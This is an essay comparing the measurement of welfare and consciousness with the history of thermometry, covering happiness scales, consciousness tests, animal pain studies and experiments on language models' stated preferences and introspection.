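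Wodak also thinks that researchers would believe the steps were equal even if they weren't, because they write the answers as numerals, and numerals are evenly spaced. He compares this to thinking that 32 °F is twice as hot as 16 °F.

He applies this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Roger Crisp. In one outcome, two groups of equal size each have a welfare of 50, and in the other, one group has 10 and the other 90. Most readers prefer the equal outcome. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, seem to have no reason to agree, because both totals are 100. But suppose readers unknowingly imagine a compressed scale, on which 10, 50 and 90 stand for real welfare levels of 5, 65 and 83.75. The totals are then 130 for the equal outcome and 88.75 for the unequal one, so a utilitarian would prefer the equal outcome too.

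Larroulet Philippi (2023), in *Well-Being Measurements and the Linearity Assumption*, accepts that nobody has shown the steps to be equal but rejects most of what Wodak infers from this. Crisp's numbers are about welfare itself, so facts about survey scales can't make them wrong. The evidence from loudness experiments is also weak, because they compare people's reports with an external physical quantity, while a happiness survey compares people's reports with what they feel. Some of the researchers Wodak cites found that people compress a scale with 50 options but not one with fewer than 10, and most happiness scales have 11 or fewer.

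Larroulet Philippi's most useful point is that many comparisons don't need the steps on a scale to be equal. Two patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 every minute during a colonoscopy. One patient's ratings peaked at 8 and totaled 68.1, while the other's peaked at 9 but totaled only 27.2. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used data like these to argue that people give too much weight to the worst moment when they look back on an experience. Wodak objects that the totals are meaningless unless the steps are equal. But even if the step from 8 to 9 were ten times as large as the others, the second patient's total would rise only to 36.2, still far below 68.1.

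The same applies to averages. Richard Easterlin's study of income used a happiness scale with three options. To conclude that the richest group was happier on average than the next richest, we need to assume only that the gap between the bottom two options is less than eight times the gap between the top two.

In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) tested how people use such scales and found only mild departures from equal steps. They then re-examined more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers on well-being, and found that departures of this size rarely change whether an effect is positive or negative. This is good evidence that surveys are reliable about the direction of an effect, but it gives less support to claims about the effect's size.

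Equal steps on each person's scale would not be enough to make two people's answers comparable. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two requirements, that each person's steps be equal and that a given number mean the same to everyone. If Ann says 7 whenever she feels as Bob does when he says 5, comparing their answers is misleading even if both scales have equal steps. Averaging over large groups of similar people reduces this problem because differences in how individuals use the numbers should partly cancel, but nothing similar would cancel a difference between humans and octopuses.

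### Checking a test against a worse one

Under hedonism, only something conscious can have welfare. Researchers who study consciousness rely largely on what people say about their experiences, and critics argue that there is nothing to check these reports against.

In a typical experiment on conscious perception, a shape flashes on a screen, and the participant says first whether it was a square or a diamond and then whether they saw it or guessed. Accuracy and reports of seeing can diverge. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual part of the brain, identify things better than chance while insisting they see nothing. Most researchers conclude that correct answers don't prove consciousness and that only the person's own report does. Elizabeth Irvine objects that nobody can then tell when a report is wrong.

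In *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, Michel replies with the history of thermometers. People checked the first thermoscopes against their own sense of hot and cold, although they knew this sense was unreliable. If someone moves one hand from warm water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. Water can't be at two temperatures at once, so something must be wrong with the sensation. Thermoscopes agreed with sensation in ordinary cases and avoided this contradiction, which made them the better instrument.

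Michel thinks we can come to trust reports of consciousness in the same way. Two principles replace the rule that water has only one temperature. The first is that the better people see something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. When a large picture of a squirrel stays on the screen for three seconds, good performance is a reasonable sign of consciousness, and people's reports match it. The second is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. In blindsight, this is a reason to trust the report over the performance. Reports are therefore as good a measure of consciousness as performance in the easy cases, and a better one in some hard cases.

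This answers the claim that calibration is impossible, which is all Michel intends it to do. He doesn't say that anyone has completed a calibration. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness* he criticizes researchers for failing to ask whether a scale for rating one's own awareness measures what they intend it to.

Mckilliam is less hopeful. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, he argues that our limited access to consciousness makes it hard to choose between theories of it. He also sees serious difficulties for epistemic iteration, the repeated correction that Callendar and Le Chatelier used on air thermometers.

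Both of Michel's principles also come from experience with people. One, that people can usually tell what they are conscious of, doesn't help with an octopus, which can't report anything. A language model can produce reports, but assuming that it can usually tell whether it is conscious would beg the question.

### Outward from human adults

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), Bayne, Seth and colleagues propose a way to reach such cases gradually. They review tests that researchers have used or suggested. In one, doctors ask an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and check for the brain activity that healthy people show when they imagine the same thing. In another, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex its electrical response is. A test designed for animals measures whether they can learn flexibly, such as by linking a new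 combination of sights to a later reward and then unlearning the link.

Nobody has an independent way to know which patients or animals are conscious. Bayne and colleagues doubt that we can currently use a theory to decide. Scientists take at least 22 theories of consciousness seriously, and the number is growing. Most describe adult humans, so it is unclear how to apply them to anything else.

They suggest treating consciousness as a natural kind, a category whose members share an underlying nature, and they cite thermometry as their model, because thermometers came to correct the intuitive judgements that people had used to develop them. The procedure for consciousness would have several stages:

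1. Researchers compare the tests in adults who can say what they experience, and give more trust to tests that agree.
2. They apply the trusted tests to a neighbouring group, such as infants or unresponsive patients, perhaps with a new test that doesn't work on healthy adults.
3. If most of the tests agree there and one does not, they trust that one less, even for adults.
4. They take the revised tests to a more distant group and repeat the process.

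This is a careful version of Chang's mutual grounding. It depends on the tests having different sources of error, so that they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. It also depends on knowing which groups are neighbours, which Bayne and colleagues leave open. A newborn is closer in ancestry to an adult human than an octopus is, but the octopus may be closer in abilities.

They compare studying consciousness only in humans to studying the chemical elements only in copper. The history of temperature gives a more specific reason for caution, since the kinetic rule worked for gases but failed for the electrons in copper. A marker that accompanies consciousness in every human could likewise fail in another species. Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, says that a later paper by Michel makes a convincing case against one such inference. Even if people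 are conscious whenever they learn to connect two events separated by a pause, it doesn't follow that an animal that can learn this way is conscious.

If an animal does feel, how precise a scale we need for its welfare depends on the use. Browning argues in *The measurability of subjective animal welfare* that some uses need only an order, some need intervals and some need ratios, and that we have sufficient reason to think subjective welfare is suitable for such measurement. For example, a farmer choosing the better of two cages for a hen needs only an order, but has to compare intervals to decide whether a larger cage would help the hen more than better food.

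Comparisons between animals are harder. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), Browning points out that if two animals differ in some sign of stress, they may feel differently, or they may feel the same and show it differently. Within a species, we can often reasonably assume that similar animals show similar feelings in similar ways, but that assumption gets weaker as the animals become less alike.

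Combining pains of different strengths is difficult even for one animal. Welfare Footprint estimates how many hours an animal spends at each of four intensities of pain. Schuck-Paim, Alonso and Hamilton, who work on the project, say this is not yet a unified measure of suffering. Suppose one hen has 50 hours of moderate pain and 1 hour of severe pain, while another has 10 hours of moderate pain and 3 hours of severe pain. If an hour of severe pain is as bad as 20 hours of moderate pain, the two hens have suffered equally. If it is worse than that, the second hen has suffered more, and if it is less bad, the first has. Recording hours and intensity separately is a little like distinguishing the quantity of heat from its temperature, except that physicists know how to relate the two.

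### What language models say and choose

A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of human text to produce text. People can ask it what it likes, which they can't do with an octopus, but it is unclear what its answer is evidence of.

Tagliabue and Dung, in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), tested whether such answers agree with behaviour. In one experiment they asked models about their preferences, then let them move through a virtual environment and choose between alternatives. The models' stated preferences generally correlated well with their choices. In a second experiment they gave the models a questionnaire about well-being, covering topics such as autonomy and purpose in life, and changed the prompts in ways that should have made no difference. The answers generally changed, although partly in consistent patterns.

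The second result is a serious reason not to treat the answers as measurements. A welfare score that depends on the wording of the prompt fails the test that Regnault applied to mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass. Tagliabue and Dung call their results promising but nuanced, which seems fair for the preferences but too favorable for the questionnaire.

Even the agreement between a program's words and its choices can be explained without assuming that it has welfare. In human writing, characters who say they love poetry usually choose poetry. A program trained to continue human text will tend to reproduce this pattern whether or not it wants or feels anything. Its statements and choices come from the same training, so the two measures could easily share an error. They are more like two thermometers filled with the same liquid than like Pouillet's thermocouple and alcohol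 thermometers, which worked on different principles.

Bayne and colleagues make the same point about obeying instructions. It is strong evidence of consciousness when an unresponsive patient imagines playing tennis on request, but very weak evidence when an artificial system follows a request, because people build such systems to follow requests. One proposed test for machines is meant to avoid this problem by checking whether a system comes up with ideas about inner experience on its own. The test requires that the system has not learned those ideas from people, and ordinary language models are trained on a great deal of writing about consciousness.

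In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had language models play a game in which they chose between options to score points. The instructions said that the highest-scoring option also carried a penalty of pain. Several models chose that option when the stated pain was mild and avoided it when the stated pain was intense. An animal that behaved this way would provide evidence of pain, but the models may have been imitating such behavior, since the experimenters had only written the word "pain" and a level of intensity.

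The objection from imitation shows only that the usual markers are poor evidence that a language model feels. Their absence would also be poor evidence that it doesn't, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings as easily as to claim them.

Researchers would learn more from a measure that doesn't depend on what the model has read. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tried something like this in 2025. He altered the activity inside a model so that it represented a particular concept, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model he tested detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Because the experimenter knows the right answer, this is closer to checking a thermometer at a fixed point. But it tests only whether a model can report on its own processing, not whether that processing feels like anything.

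### How well the comparison holds

Scientists extended temperature to new materials with the help of instruments that worked in both old and new cases, a natural zero, a unifying theory, and contact between bodies. Welfare has partial counterparts to some of these.

People trusted alcohol thermometers below −39 °C, where mercury freezes, partly because they had worked alongside mercury thermometers just above that temperature. Welfare researchers lose verbal reports when they move from people to other animals. In people, they can compare reports with choices and physiology, and in other mammals they can still compare choices with physiology. Some of the same tests also work on very different animals. Robyn Crook (2021) adapted a test used on rats and injected octopuses with dilute acid. The octopuses later avoided the place where this had happened, and injured octopuses came to prefer a place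 where they had received a local anaesthetic.

Intermediate species strengthen the case because they let researchers extend a test in small steps. Chimpanzees are much like humans, monkeys are like chimpanzees, and so on through mammals to fish. But the chain follows ancestry, so to reach octopuses it has to go back more than 500 million years to a common ancestor, then forward along a separate line. That ancestor had a very simple nervous system and may have felt nothing, so even if the evidence holds at each step from humans to fish, researchers can't simply extend it to octopuses.

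There is no such chain for artificial systems. Language is the most obvious thing they share with people, but imitation makes it unreliable evidence. The best overlapping case would be a person who could still report their experiences after electronics had replaced much of their brain, but nobody has yet been in that position.

Absolute zero is the lowest point on the Kelvin scale for ordinary matter, whereas a welfare scale seems to need a neutral point in the middle, because some experiences are bad for whoever has them. Negative temperatures don't help here, because they are hotter than all positive temperatures and their sign has nothing to do with good or bad.

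Behaviour gives some evidence about where the neutral point is, because an animal will work to end some states and prolong others. But when a rat presses a lever to end a noise, this shows only that it prefers whatever comes next, which might also be unpleasant. To find the neutral point, researchers would need to know whether the rat would choose the noise over feeling nothing.

The sign is even less clear in systems that learn from rewards, which are numbers whose total over time a program is trained to maximize. Suppose each reward counts for 10% less with every step into the future, and the task never ends. If an engineer adds 10 to every reward, the total for every possible course of action rises by 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100, so the best course of action stays the same, even if this turns every penalty into a positive reward. Whether a reward is positive or negative matters only if the program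 can end the task, because continuing then raises the total if the remaining rewards are positive and lowers it if they are negative.

People had reliable thermometers for about 150 years before Boltzmann counted microstates, so the lack of an accepted unifying theory of consciousness or welfare today doesn't show that there won't be one. But without one, nobody has a principled way to decide what an unfamiliar case has in common with the familiar ones.

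Formulas that apply to both brains and programs are easy to find. Certain brain cells that release dopamine become more active when a reward is better than expected, and many learning programs calculate the same difference between actual and expected reward. Defining pleasure as that difference would attribute pleasure to a short program that learns to play noughts and crosses. The dopamine signal also seems to have more to do with wanting and learning than with enjoyment, since Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine still make the facial movements that normally go with tasting something sweet. The market with a "temperature" of 10.5 coins had a similar fault, since it fitted the formula but couldn't exchange anything with a physical object such as a cup of tea.

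Different concerns come into contact when a single creature makes a choice, although welfare doesn't flow between creatures as heat flows between bodies. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel (2009) gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells and found that the crabs were more likely to abandon a less preferred kind of shell than a preferred one. The crabs apparently weighed the shock against the quality of the shell, which suggests that they put two different things on one scale.

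An animal's choice between two options is the best known counterpart to thermal contact, and indifference between them corresponds to equilibrium. If a crab is indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, it should also be indifferent between A and C, which corresponds to the zeroth law. Experimenters can check this, just as they can check whether thermometers agree. With enough such choices, they could estimate how many hours of moderate pain are as bad to a hen as one hour of severe pain. They wouldn't need to know how the hen's brain produces pain, just as the zeroth law applies to bodies whatever they are made of.

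But each creature's choices put only its own states on a scale. Ann and Bob could make millions of choices without revealing how to convert his unit into hers, and the same is true of a crab and a human. A third person could choose on behalf of both, but would first have to estimate how much each outcome matters to each of them. An actual equivalent of thermal contact might require joining two nervous systems so that one subject felt both creatures' pains and could choose between them. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the pains felt the same as before.

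Defenders of comparison can reply that we compare people's pains every day without joining their brains, and that it would be absurd to stop. A doctor who treats a broken leg before a grazed knee isn't guessing. This is convincing for people, who have similar bodies and brains. With other species, the comparison relies increasingly on assumptions about similarity, and we have nothing like heat flow to correct them. If physicists had assigned radiation twice its true temperature, they would have discovered the error when a wall in equilibrium with it failed to warm up. If someone decided that an octopus's worst pain matters half as much as a human's, and the right figure was a tenth, no known experiment would reveal the mistake.
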